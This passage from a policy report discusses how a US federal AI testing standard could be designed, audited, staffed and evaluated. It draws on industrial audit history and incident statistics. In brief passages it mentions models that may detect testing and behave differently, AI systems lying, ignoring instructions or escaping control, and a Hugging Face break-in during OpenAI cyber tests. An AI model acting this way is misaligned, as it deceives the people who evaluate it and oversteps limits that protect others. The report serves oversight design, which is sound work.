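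The Justice Department accused eClinicalWorks, which sold software for keeping patients' medical records, of a much simpler trick. Doctors could receive federal payments for using certified software, which had to handle a standard set of drug codes. The department said the company programmed in only the 16 codes that it knew the test would use. eClinicalWorks paid $155 million in 2017 to settle this and other allegations, without admitting wrongdoing.

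If the tester had drawn 16 codes at random from the thousands in use, the software would almost certainly have failed. Secret test questions, such as AILuminate's, guard against the same trick in AI. They would not have caught Volkswagen, whose software detected the test conditions without relying on advance knowledge of the test's contents.

### Which features go with real effects, and would they work for AI?

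The schemes with the best results had several features in common, as the table shows.

| Scheme | Who chooses the checker | Surprise checks | Consequence of a bad result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | Very little oversight of auditors | Severe on paper, but auditors hid violations | Widespread false reports |
| Gujarat, new rules | Random assignment | 20% of readings | Closure or loss of utilities for the worst violations | More honest reports and less pollution |
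| California inspections | The regulator | Yes | Fines | Fewer injuries |
| Crash-test ratings | The Institute does its own tests | Occasional new tests | Bad publicity | Ratings predict deaths |
| Responsible Care, early years | The company assesses itself | None | None in practice | No fall in pollution, possibly fewer accidents |

The features tend to come together, so these cases can't show how much each contributes. They also carry over to AI to different degrees.

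**Measuring outcomes.** Gujarat's auditors measured pollution itself, while Responsible Care asked mainly whether companies had good procedures. California's inspectors also check compliance with rules, but researchers could count injuries to see whether the inspections worked. Researchers can count some AI harms the same way, such as break-ins by AI agents. Catastrophes are too rare for this, so regulators have to use substitutes, such as a model's success in attacking a simulated network. No known study shows how closely those substitutes track real damage, as the crash-test study did for cars.

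**Surprise re-checks** should work well for AI, because a regulator could repeat a test remotely or try the model through an ordinary customer account. Re-checks in Gujarat usually came 10 days after the audit, and an AI company might update its model in that time, so developers would need to keep the exact version that the first tester used. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, even if the company doesn't know about the re-check. Regulators would therefore need records of how models behave in ordinary use, much as researchers had to test Volkswagen's cars on the road.

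Under the September accord, each AI company hires its own auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old rules. Aircraft makers have a similar conflict of interest when their own employees certify parts of their designs. The problems in Gujarat are a warning, but they won't necessarily recur in AI. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports despite depending on the company for access. Duflo and colleagues think a good reputation may matter more to auditors in a market with only a few of them, but they note that even very concentrated markets in the United States have failed to keep reports reliable.

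Randomly assigning auditors would be harder in AI because few organisations can test a frontier model well, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they need time to learn a client's business, an approach that would suit audits of AI companies.

**Sanctions that companies can't escape by leaving**

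When King and Lenox wrote, Responsible Care had not expelled any member for failing to follow its codes, and a company could avoid the codes by leaving the trade association. In Gujarat, plants that didn't file an audit risked closure, although roughly 30% still didn't file in a given year. An AI developer with serious problems could withdraw from the accord. A federal law could cover every developer operating in the United States, but it would have less power over a foreign company that released a dangerous model for anyone to download.

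Rules about who checks a product, how often they return and what they can punish stay useful much longer than particular tests do, even when the product changes every month. Congress could therefore borrow more from how Gujarat organised its audits than from the tests the auditors ran.

Nuclear power may be the closest match to frontier AI, since it also has few companies and rare but potentially catastrophic accidents. American nuclear operators have their own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged it highly successful, partly because a federal regulator backed it. The Institute twice gave its own assessment to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. But Rees studied a single industry without a comparison group, and nuclear operators competed with one another much less than AI companies do.

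## How would one know whether an AI testing standard was reducing harm?

One could compare the number of serious incidents before and after the standard takes effect, but this could take about a decade because such incidents are rare and a federal standard would cover only a handful of companies. Other measures can show much sooner whether the testing works, though not whether the public is safer. Congress could phase in a law in ways that make its effects easier to study, but no current bill is known to require such a study.

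### What incident data record

Most public data on AI incidents come from the news. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor both collect news reports of harm involving AI, and they cover far more than frontier models. *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* features an entry about a Californian police officer who used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing. No test of a frontier model would have prevented that, so a researcher would first have to pick out the harms that the standard addresses.

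News coverage is also uneven. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that the databases miss unreported incidents and over-represent those involving large, English-speaking companies. According to *Scheming in the wild* (2026), the databases favour novel or emotive events, and entries can appear months late. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) points out that slow-building harms, such as a child's emotional dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single event to report.

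It can even be unclear what to count. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Of the 12, six described individual cases, three described many cases at once, and three reported safety tests that had provoked harmful answers. They estimated that the 2025 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations, compared with two in 2024. The increase was therefore sixfold when counting entries, but more than 5,000-fold when counting conversations. A law requiring more testing would probably also add entries about tests.

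Legally required reports are more focused but harder to access. In California, frontier developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A report must give the incident's date and nature and state whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The public cannot obtain the reports through records requests. CalMatters (2025) reported that the state will share them with legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed.

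From 2028, the FRONTIER Act's July text would give Congress and the President a yearly summary of incidents, with the details anonymised and combined. If researchers received only this summary, they could not tell whether the companies with the best test results had the fewest incidents.

The two laws would also define incidents differently. FRONTIER's list of critical safety incidents includes any "loss of control" of a frontier model, whether or not anyone is hurt. The Hugging Face break-in, which California's office said was below its threshold, would plausibly qualify. Moving from the state definition to the federal one could therefore raise the incident count even if models behaved the same way.

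### Why a good law can look like a failure

Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count of incidents depends on how likely people are to notice and report an incident, how much people use AI, and how often that use causes harm. A testing standard is meant to reduce how often AI use causes harm, but it may also make companies look harder for problems and report more of them.

Suppose there are 40 serious incidents in the year before a law takes effect, and people report a quarter of them. The law halves the number of incidents to 20, but its reporting rules raise the share reported to the government to three-quarters. Reported incidents rise from 10 to 15, and the law's opponents can cite official figures showing a 50% increase.

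The Loss of Control Observatory, a British project that tracks reports of AI systems lying, ignoring instructions or escaping their users' control, recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026. That was almost double the June figure, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). In the same month, the Hugging Face break-in became public and powerful new models from Anthropic and OpenAI became widely available. The count may have risen because models misbehaved more often, because more people were using them, or because more people were watching for misbehaviour. The observatory started only in February, so there is no earlier July for comparison.

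Companies' own figures have the same problem. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that figures such as the number of banned accounts rise when a company spends more on detection. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents when it introduced a framework for reporting misalignment (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Later that month, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter.

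Dividing incidents by the amount of AI use would help, but companies publish little of the necessary data. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the highest plausible value is more than a hundred times the lowest. A regulator with access to companies' usage records could make better estimates.

### How long would a count of incidents take?

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the companies covered by a standard have four serious incidents a year and report all of them, and the standard halves the rate to two. A researcher compares equal periods before and after the standard begins. She wants an 80% chance of detecting this effect (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none (the 5% significance level).

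1. If the standard does nothing, about half of all the incidents should fall in the later period.
2. If it halves the rate, there are two incidents in a later year for every four in an earlier one, so only a third should fall in the later period.
3. The number of incidents needed to tell a third from a half is approximately [(1.96 × √(½ × ½) + 0.84 × √(⅓ × ⅔)) ÷ (½ − ⅓)]², or 68. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.
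4. One year before the standard and one year after it produce six incidents between them. Collecting 68 therefore takes about 11 years on each side.

This calculation allows for the standard making things worse. If the researcher tests only for a fall, 1.645 replaces 1.96, and she needs about 54 incidents, or nine years on each side. With only three years on each side, she has roughly one chance in four of detecting the effect, even if the standard has halved the number of incidents.

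| Incidents a year before the standard | True reduction | Years needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Half | 45 |
| 4 | Half | 11 |
| 4 | A quarter | 55 |
| 40 | Half | 1.1 |

The real wait could be longer, because the example assumes that incidents are independent and that nothing else changes. Over two decades, AI models and the companies that make them would change enormously, and any of those changes could explain a fall in incidents.

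The last row of the table shows the value of counting less serious events. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends mandatory reports of near misses, including those that occur during training, testing and internal use. If companies had 40 near misses a year, a researcher could detect a halving in about 14 months. A halving would be evidence of less harm only if near misses and serious incidents have similar causes and companies keep reporting the same share of their near misses. They might report a smaller share if each report brought bad publicity or a fine. GovAI suggests trying legal protections for companies that report early and candidly.

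### Measures that give an answer sooner

A regulator can check how well testers find faults by having a developer prepare copies of a model with known ones. For example, a bioweapon filter might not run on one route into the model, a fault Anthropic found in its own systems. Testers who found 17 of 20 planted faults would probably find most real faults of the same kinds, but the exercise can't show how they would do with faults that nobody thought to plant. The developer could also easily rig it by choosing obvious faults or warning the testers, so an independent body should choose the faults and keep them secret.

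The regulator can also have two testers examine the same model separately. Similar scores show only that the test is consistent, but the regulator can use the overlap between the flaws they find to estimate how many both missed. Suppose one tester finds 12 serious flaws, the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second tester found half of the first one's flaws, so if it was equally good at finding the rest, its 10 flaws are about half of the total. That implies about 20 flaws, of which the testers together found 16 and missed about four.

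Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The estimate of missed flaws is too low if both testers use the same tools and find the same easy flaws. If the testers secretly shared their findings, they would appear to have missed almost nothing.

The share of serious flaws found before release is closer to what the public cares about. If testers find 15 flaws before a model's release and users find five afterwards, the share is 75%. But users have had less time to find flaws in the newest model, so its share will look too good unless the regulator counts only flaws found within a fixed period after release, such as six months, along with those found before it. A company could improve its share by recording trivial flaws as serious before release, or by calling a widely available version a "preview". The measure also misses harm that occurs before release, as at Hugging Face.

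Time to repair measures how quickly a company fixes the flaws testers find. Outsiders can rarely calculate it, because companies mostly record fixes in internal documents, as *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) explains. FRONTIER would create part of the record by giving a top-tier developer 14 days after an assessment to describe what it had done or planned to do about the problems. Its verifier would then have seven days to judge whether that was adequate. Neither deadline requires the repair to be complete. A company could also look fast by fixing easy flaws first or declaring a flaw fixed too early, so the regulator should retest repairs and count the flaws that remain open.

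The number of releases that a test delayed or changed is the best of these measures for showing that results affect decisions. It can't show that the decisions were right, since a regulator that delayed harmless models would score well. A count of zero could mean that developers are making safer models in anticipation of the test, or that the test is so easy that every model passes. Companies could also blame a test for a delay that they had already planned. To check such claims, the regulator would have to record the company's planned release date and safeguards before testing began.

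### Study designs that a statute could include

**Random re-testing** is the easiest design to adopt. FRONTIER's July text lets the Under Secretary order another assessment to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings, but does not require choosing those findings at random. Random selection would keep verifiers from predicting which findings will be checked, as it did for the auditors in Gujarat.

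The small number of companies limits how much a regulator could learn by repeating assessments. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier laboratories at roughly five. If each had two assessments a year, the minimum under FRONTIER for its top tier, repeating 20% of them would provide only two comparisons. The regulator could learn more by repeating randomly chosen tests within each assessment. Repeat testing would show whether the results were accurate, but not whether accurate results reduced harm.

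Staggered start dates would allow a comparison between companies already under the standard and companies still waiting. A lottery should decide the order, since starting with the most dangerous companies would make the standard look bad. But if the lottery chose two of five companies to start first, there would be only ten possible draws, and luck alone would give both of them better records than the other three one time in ten. A test based only on the lottery therefore could not reach the 5% significance level.

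Starting testing at the five companies one at a time would help, because there are 120 possible orders. But incidents would still be rare, and a company waiting its turn might copy the others or prepare early, which would hide some of the effect. Congress would also have to accept that some companies would go without testing for longer. That is easier to defend if there are too few qualified testers to start with every company at once.

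**Comparing companies on either side of a threshold** avoids the need for a lottery. A company with slightly less than $5 billion in revenue over three years may be much like one with slightly more, but only the larger one could fall into FRONTIER's top tier. There are so few frontier developers, though, that none may be close to the threshold, and a company might hold down its recorded spending to stay below it. FRONTIER would recalculate each company's tier monthly, so a researcher could instead compare a company's record before and after it moved up. But companies usually move up because they are growing, and growth alone could change their number of incidents.

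For a **published baseline**, companies would have to report incidents and the early measures before the testing duties began. FRONTIER would provide some of this by accident, because incident reporting is due to start within 180 days, while top-tier companies would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the first one was licensed. At the invented rate, a one-year baseline would contain only four incidents, but it could include dozens of repairs and near misses. A longer baseline would improve the data but leave the public unprotected for longer.

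A **scheduled review** would make Congress look at the evidence. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill comes closest to requiring one, because its testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Seven years is shorter than the nine to eleven years in the example above, so the review would have to rely mainly on early measures. The statute should name those measures in advance so that supporters and opponents can't each choose the ones that favour their side.

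### Does any current bill require this?

FRONTIER's July text requires several reports and reviews, but no study of whether the law reduces harm. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on the number, capacity and independence of verifiers. The Commerce Secretary would report twice a year on emergency orders, and the Under Secretary would review the rules for safety frameworks every year. These reports and reviews could all show the system working as planned even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

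The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is meant to give Congress "empirical data" for regulating AI, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It would require the Energy Department to analyse its test results and update its plan for permanent oversight at least once a year. Those results would measure what models can do, but not whether testing them had prevented harm. When the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced the outline of the SAFE AI Act, it listed safety frameworks, incident reporting and greater transparency, but no study of the law's effects.

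Congress could easily amend FRONTIER to add the early measures to the Government Accountability Office's annual report and give the office's auditors access to each company's incident records. The office could then publish its findings without naming the companies.

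## Who should do the testing, and who should pay them?

A federal law could rely on tests by the developer, by a government-approved private body, or by government staff. Outside testers are more independent, but they usually see only what the developer agrees to show them, and some also depend on its money. There are only about five frontier developers, so the government could plausibly test every major model itself if Congress paid for enough staff and shielded their findings from political pressure.

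### How the three testers compare

| | Developer | Approved private body | Government staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Fullest | What the developer grants, unless a law requires more | The same, plus classified intelligence |
| Skill | Knows the model best, but may lack weapons expertise | Strong in specialisms such as deception or biology | Strong on weapons and intelligence, but struggles to match private pay |
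| Speed | Can test throughout training | Quick to hire, but often has only days with a model | Can be quick, though security clearances cause delays |
| Secrecy | No outsider sees the model | Could leak secrets, including to a rival it also tests | Can handle classified material, but may hide results from the public |
| Independence | None | Weak if the developer chooses and pays it | No client to please, but exposed to political pressure |
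| Number of models | All its own | Could grow with demand | Probably enough for five developers, with more money |

Developers will keep testing their own models under any law, because they need the results to build those models. The law has to specify whose results will be used to judge whether a company has complied.

Outside testers can add expertise as well as independence. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, notes that they can check a safety conclusion with a different method or design tests in specialised fields. It says they may be especially useful in classified areas, where developers may lack the necessary data.

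Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, estimated that probably only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety testing of frontier AI. METR had at most about 50 staff, while the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. Outside testers rarely got more than a few weeks with a model.

Giving testers deeper access would increase the risk of leaks. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing the "clean team" from company mergers, a group that sees confidential material but takes no part in decisions that could exploit it. Testers could also work at the developer's offices, on devices that it monitors. That protects the developer's secrets but could let it watch the tests and prepare for the next ones, so Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments that the developer can't observe.

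### Delegation and the Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator can also let a company's own employees do the checking for it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this with aircraft makers. Some Boeing employees act as the FAA's representatives while Boeing pays them.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. By then the FAA was letting Boeing certify 96% of the aircraft's parts itself, according to Brundage and colleagues. In internal surveys, 39% of respondents reported "undue pressure" from managers and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Managers often overruled technical experts who did raise them.

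A regulator that delegates testing can miss a danger that people inside the company have already noticed. It can also end up with too little expertise of its own to ask the right questions.

The case for delegation is that the maker's engineers know the design best. A regulator that checked every part itself would need far more staff and would delay safe aircraft along with dangerous ones. Commercial flying in developed countries also achieved its exceptional safety record while makers were doing a growing share of the certification. After the crashes, Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened whistleblower protections, but did not end delegation.

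The EU makes a similar distinction for many consumer products. Makers may declare that a product meets the rules if they test it against agreed standards, keep the records and accept legal responsibility. For high-risk products, an accredited outside body must review the design and run tests.

This defence is weaker for frontier AI. Aircraft makers have a strong commercial reason to prevent crashes, because crashes put passengers off flying. But AI can harm people who never chose to use it. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI ran its cyber tests. There are also no agreed standards for the most dangerous abilities. A regulator could reasonably let a developer certify that its logs are complete and then check a random sample, but letting the developer certify that its model is safe enough to release would be much riskier.

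### What a real audit would need

Brundage and colleagues want outside testing to become more like financial auditing, with deep access to non-public information. They compared practice in January 2026 with that goal in nine areas.

| Area | Practice in January 2026 | Proposed audit |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Sparse; details depend on what the tester and developer agree | Standard public reports, with reasons for anything removed |
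| Access | Mostly what any member of the public can get | Comparable to that of a trusted engineer inside the company |
| Rigour | A fraction of the effort of the best internal teams | At least as high as in other safety-critical industries |
| Standardisation | One-off contracts and emerging norms | Clear professional norms, with incentives to follow them |
| Monitoring | Single snapshots | Continuous checks that downgrade a finding when the system changes |
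| Scope | Mainly what the model can do | The whole company, including security and governance |
| Scale | A few developers volunteer | Every frontier developer takes part |
| Independence | Testers depend on the company's goodwill | Access and income are secure whatever they find |
| Maturity | A few specialist groups and government institutes | Public and private testers who develop good practice together |

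They also propose four "assurance levels", which indicate how much readers can trust an audit. Level 1 matches the best current practice and would be the minimum for frontier AI. At level 2, the near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors would see more private information, rely less on the company's own statements and examine the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Financial auditors often fail to detect such deception in the companies they audit.

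Access and scope have improved most since January, at least at Anthropic and OpenAI. Both have started hosting embedded assessors, who work inside the company. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that they examine how a company monitors its AI agents, what it permits them to do and how well its models are aligned. The work would be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. Such a team might have noticed the activity on OpenAI's servers in May 2026.

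Independence has improved much less, because the companies still decide whom to let in.

Brundage and colleagues propose leaving most audits to private firms and nonprofits. A body like the one that oversees auditors of listed American companies would inspect the testers' work and could withdraw their accreditation. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI. They stand to gain from a larger private market, but they also know better than most people what testers currently lack.

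### Independent verification organisations

Fathom, which promotes independent verification, would rely more on competition. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a model in which government sets the safety outcomes that AI systems must achieve, and licensed private bodies compete to verify them. AI companies choose whether to take part. The model builds on work by Gillian Hadfield, who helped develop the idea of "regulatory markets", in which private regulators compete under government supervision.

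Companies would join partly for legal protection. A verified company would get a rebuttable presumption that it had met a heightened standard of care, according to *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*, Digital Watch's summary of a conference session. Verification might also help the company get insurance and attract customers.

California has already adopted part of this model. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed one law establishing standards for independent verification organisations and another creating a registry of AI evaluators, as Johnson (2026) reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Newsom also asked experts to advise whether the state should require evaluators inside the companies that develop the most powerful systems.

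Competing verifiers could update their methods quickly, but they could also compete by being lenient. Suppose a developer's model breaks into a simulated network in three of 20 attempts. The developer could ask several verifiers how they would judge that result, then hire the most lenient one and still get the legal protection.

Fathom's chief executive wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. But the threat of losing a licence is a weak incentive to guard against catastrophic risks, because a careless verifier could work for years before a model it had verified caused a disaster.

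The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, has a broader concern about poorly designed assessment. Its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) sets out eight factors that the group considers necessary for effective outside assessment. The companion piece, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), explains that without them, assessors might overlook the most consequential risks or the harms that affect people most, or the system might "do more to protect AI companies than people". Fathom's legal presumption would have that effect if a lenient verifier could grant it.

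### When the tested company pays

A tester that depends on its client for income has a reason to please it, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, because the client may not hire it again after a harsh report. Even an honest tester whose client makes no threats may give that client the benefit of the doubt on close questions.

Having few clients further threatens a testing firm's independence. In other fields, auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their fees, according to Brundage and colleagues. If a specialist firm earned all its income in equal shares from five frontier developers, each would provide 20%, so every client would exceed both thresholds.

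Selling other services to the same client adds to the conflict of interest. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Through its consulting, Andersen also ended up auditing work it had helped design.

The September accord calls for independent assessments but doesn't specify who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) argued in *Schellman CEO*. Her firm sells accredited assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but she is right about these omissions.

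Testers have begun to write their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, publishes a standard called AEF-1, which requires disclosure of potential conflicts of interest. Its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), goes further and says that frontier companies should not own, govern or have other significant business with the organisations whose staff they host, and that no reward should depend on the findings.

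Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 is full of loopholes. Its employment question asks whether evaluators "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor, so it misses recent jobs and pending offers. One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic's research was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the correct answer on the checklist was still "No". METR disclosed the talks elsewhere in the same assessment, so readers could take them into account. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

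Strict rules on past employment would exclude many qualified people from an already small field, because many have worked for a frontier developer or own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who has no financial stake in the company. Job discussions during an assessment are easier to deal with, because the evaluator can postpone them or leave the project.

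### How to weaken the developer's hold on its tester

With **pooled fees**, companies pay a levy into a fund that pays the testers, so no developer pays its own tester directly. The levy could be small. Suppose five developers each spend $3.3 billion a year on AI, about the minimum for the FRONTIER Act's top tier. A levy of 0.1% of that spending would raise about $17 million a year, more than Congress gave the Commerce Department's testing centre in fiscal 2026.

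Insurers could also pay for testing. They want accurate results because they bear the cost of accidents, but some already exclude harm caused by AI from their policies. Insurers also lose no more than a policy's limit, so they have less reason to pay for tests aimed at a catastrophe that would cost far more. Brundage and colleagues recommend more research on payment models without choosing one.

*Assignment by a third party* prevents companies from shopping for a lenient tester. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) combines it with pooled fees. The proposed federal clearinghouse would:

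- oversee AI auditing firms
- accredit auditors against minimum standards
- use industry fees to fund the field, including new firms
- assign auditors to audits.

Random assignment was also one of the changes that led auditors in Gujarat to report more honestly. The clearinghouse's main weakness is that its fees would be voluntary. A company that disliked its assigned auditor could presumably stop paying, and the companies with the most to hide might never join. A compulsory fee for every frontier developer would fix this, but it would need an act of Congress.

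**Rotation** requires a company to change testers every few years so that the two don't become too close. It does little by itself because the next tester still depends on the same client. Gujarat's old rules required rotation, but false reports were still common.

Liability gives testers a reason to report accurately, because a false report could lead to a fine, a lawsuit or the loss of a licence. In financial auditing, requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings has improved results. But liability for every missed danger would drive good testers away, since nobody can find every flaw in a frontier model. A law could instead penalise testers who misstate what they did or found, and protect those who follow good practice in good faith.

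**A right of access that developers can't withdraw over bad findings** matters even if somebody else pays for the testing, because a nonprofit that takes no money from a developer may still need its permission to test again next year. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, someone from Redwood Research wrote that being "blackballed" by developers would be "a bummer" but not an existential threat. Organisations that specialise in testing unreleased models have more to lose.

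A statute could bar a developer from ending an assessment without the regulator's consent and give the tester access to the developer's next model. If the developer refused access, the tester could report that it had been unable to confirm the developer's safety claims. Financial auditors already do something similar when evidence is missing.

Companies can ignore even a tester who has secure access. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 179 findings of significant risk from outside evaluations published between March 2023 and August 2026. For 154 of them, or 86%, it found no specific and proportionate public response by the company. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without announcing it, so the rate of inaction is probably lower. A duty to respond in writing, like the one in FRONTIER's July text, would show which problems they had dealt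 with.

### Could government staff test five developers?

The private market for AI audits is still small, and building it would take time. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government-run assessments could be faster and more independent, because there are only about five frontier laboratories. The government already has classified intelligence, weapons experts and secure computers. It lacks guaranteed access to models, the latest testing methods and enough people who can use them, but the Institute argues the government could acquire all three.

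The workload looks manageable. If five developers each released four major models a year, and assessing each model took ten people six weeks, the work would total 1,200 person-weeks a year, or about 26 full-time staff. At $500,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $13 million a year. Placing ten people permanently inside each company would take 50 staff and cost $25 million a year. Computing would cost extra, and releases might come in clusters, but both staffing bills are small for a federal programme.

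Brundage and colleagues reply that most governments struggle to hire and retain people with the necessary skills, and to keep up as models change. A staff shortage could also allow models to be released before the centre has finished testing them. Under a plan that OpenAI published in June 2026, the centre would have to evaluate models before release, but developers could go ahead if it didn't finish in time.

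The British institute is good evidence that a government can overcome the skills problem. It had £66 million a year in funding and worked with a private security firm to build a cyber test that OpenAI's models beat only in late 2026. The American centre has had far less money and less stable leadership, but Congress could pay for more staff and allow higher salaries.

Political pressure is harder to fix with money. The White House has been taking more control of the centre, and an administration could use test results to favour one company or punish another. The Federation of American Scientists argues that two recent Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have also made it harder for federal agencies to remain expert and independent, so it prefers private auditors under government oversight. But the clearinghouse it proposes would also be federal, and an administration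 could try to influence which auditor each company got.

Private auditors and government staff are vulnerable to pressure from different people, which is a good reason to use both. Government staff could run the main tests, especially those that need classified information. A private auditor, paid from a pooled fund and assigned at random, could repeat some of those tests and publish its conclusions without needing approval from the government or the developer. The auditor might expose an official who softened a result to please the industry, and government staff could catch an auditor that was too friendly to a developer.

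The argument for government testing depends on the number of developers staying small. If the law covered 50 companies, testing them would take about 260 staff under the same assumptions, and a government programme would probably need private testers for much of the routine work.

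## Could a binding standard be built on today's voluntary evaluations?

A binding standard could be built partly on today's voluntary evaluations. A law could use the test methods, experienced staff and secure ways to share unreleased models that these evaluations have produced. Congress would have to add a right of access, an agreed pass mark and a fixed consequence for a bad result, which the evaluations have not produced.

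| What a binding standard needs | What voluntary testing has produced | What a law would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Simulated networks for cyber tests, guidance on benchmarks | Methods for loss of control, and an agency to keep every method current |
| Staff | A few hundred outside testers, plus government teams | Steady funding and competitive pay |
| Access | Agreements with five developers, and assessors inside two | A right of access that developers can't withdraw, covering companies that decline today |
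| Working relations | Quick private reports of flaws, and some quick repairs | A duty to answer each finding |
| Pass mark | Each company's own thresholds | A limit chosen by a public body |
| Publication | Whatever the tester and developer agree to release | A minimum that developers must publish |
| Consequences | None fixed in advance | A power to delay or restrict a model, with an appeal |

Congress would also have to add these in a workable order. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this point about OpenAI's June 2026 plan for a federal law. The plan reads as a list of duties, but compulsory audits depend on qualified auditors, auditors depend on common standards, and those standards depend on methods that researchers have yet to develop.

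Federal agencies have turned voluntary or self-policed systems into binding ones before, in workplace safety, nuclear power and defence contracting.

### Underwriters Laboratories and the workplace regulator

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) is a private organisation that tests electrical products. After Congress created OSHA in 1970, the new regulator accepted electrical equipment for workplaces if a "nationally recognized testing laboratory" had certified it. OSHA gave two examples of such laboratories, UL and Factory Mutual.

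Other laboratories had no way to qualify, because OSHA published a procedure in 1973 but never put it into effect. MET, a small laboratory in Baltimore, applied in 1974 and waited 15 years for recognition, according to Compliance Engineering Magazine's *Lenny and Goliath* (1995), an account sympathetic to MET. OSHA admitted in 1984 that it had created a "duopoly".

MET forced the change by suing OSHA twice. OSHA settled the first suit, filed in 1982, but missed the agreed deadline. MET sued again in 1987, and a judge gave OSHA 120 days to finish its rule. The rule, published in April 1988 alongside the Federal Register's *Sunshine Act Meetings* (1988), removed the names of UL and Factory Mutual from 23 provisions. Any laboratory could then apply if it was competent and independent, checked that products continued to meet the standard, and had sound procedures for reports and complaints.

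OSHA kept independent testing by private laboratories, which was the useful part of the old system. Prices and waiting times fell as competitors entered the market.

But OSHA also recognised UL for five years without making it meet the new requirements, then let the exemption continue after that. OSHA's lead auditor concluded that some UL programmes appeared to go beyond what the rules allowed. UL still had at least 80% of the market for certifying electrical appliances and similar equipment, so OSHA could hardly suspend it. In 1995, under another court order, OSHA reinterpreted the rule to fit what UL was already doing. There was no proof that UL's programmes had endangered anyone, but OSHA had lost much of its power to discipline its main tester.

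Recognition remained slow, although an approval lasts only five years. In 2012, GAO, the congressional audit office, found that unclear guidance confused applicants and lengthened reviews. OSHA aimed to decide within 18 months, but 12 of the 29 pending applications had taken more than five years, according to Safety+Health's *GAO to OSHA*.

An AI law that named METR as the approved tester would repeat OSHA's first mistake. Slow licensing could do even more damage under the FRONTIER Act. The deadline for hiring a verifier is counted from the date the first verifier is licensed, so a badly staffed licensing office could delay the entire requirement.

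### The nuclear industry's self-policing body

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the closest American model for the self-regulatory organisation that AI companies may set up under the September accord. Utilities founded it in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, because another accident at any one plant could have ruined them all.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for oil companies. An INPO team of about 20 people, most on loan from the industry, inspected each site every two years. INPO graded the site from 1 to 5, and its president revealed the grades to the utilities' chief executives at a closed meeting. The public never saw the grades, but the industry's insurer did and charged badly graded plants more.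 A utility that left INPO would have risked losing its insurance.

INPO could also afford to hire experts. It matched industry salaries, and its 2010 budget was $99 million, about ten times what Congress gave the Commerce Department's AI testing centre for fiscal 2026.

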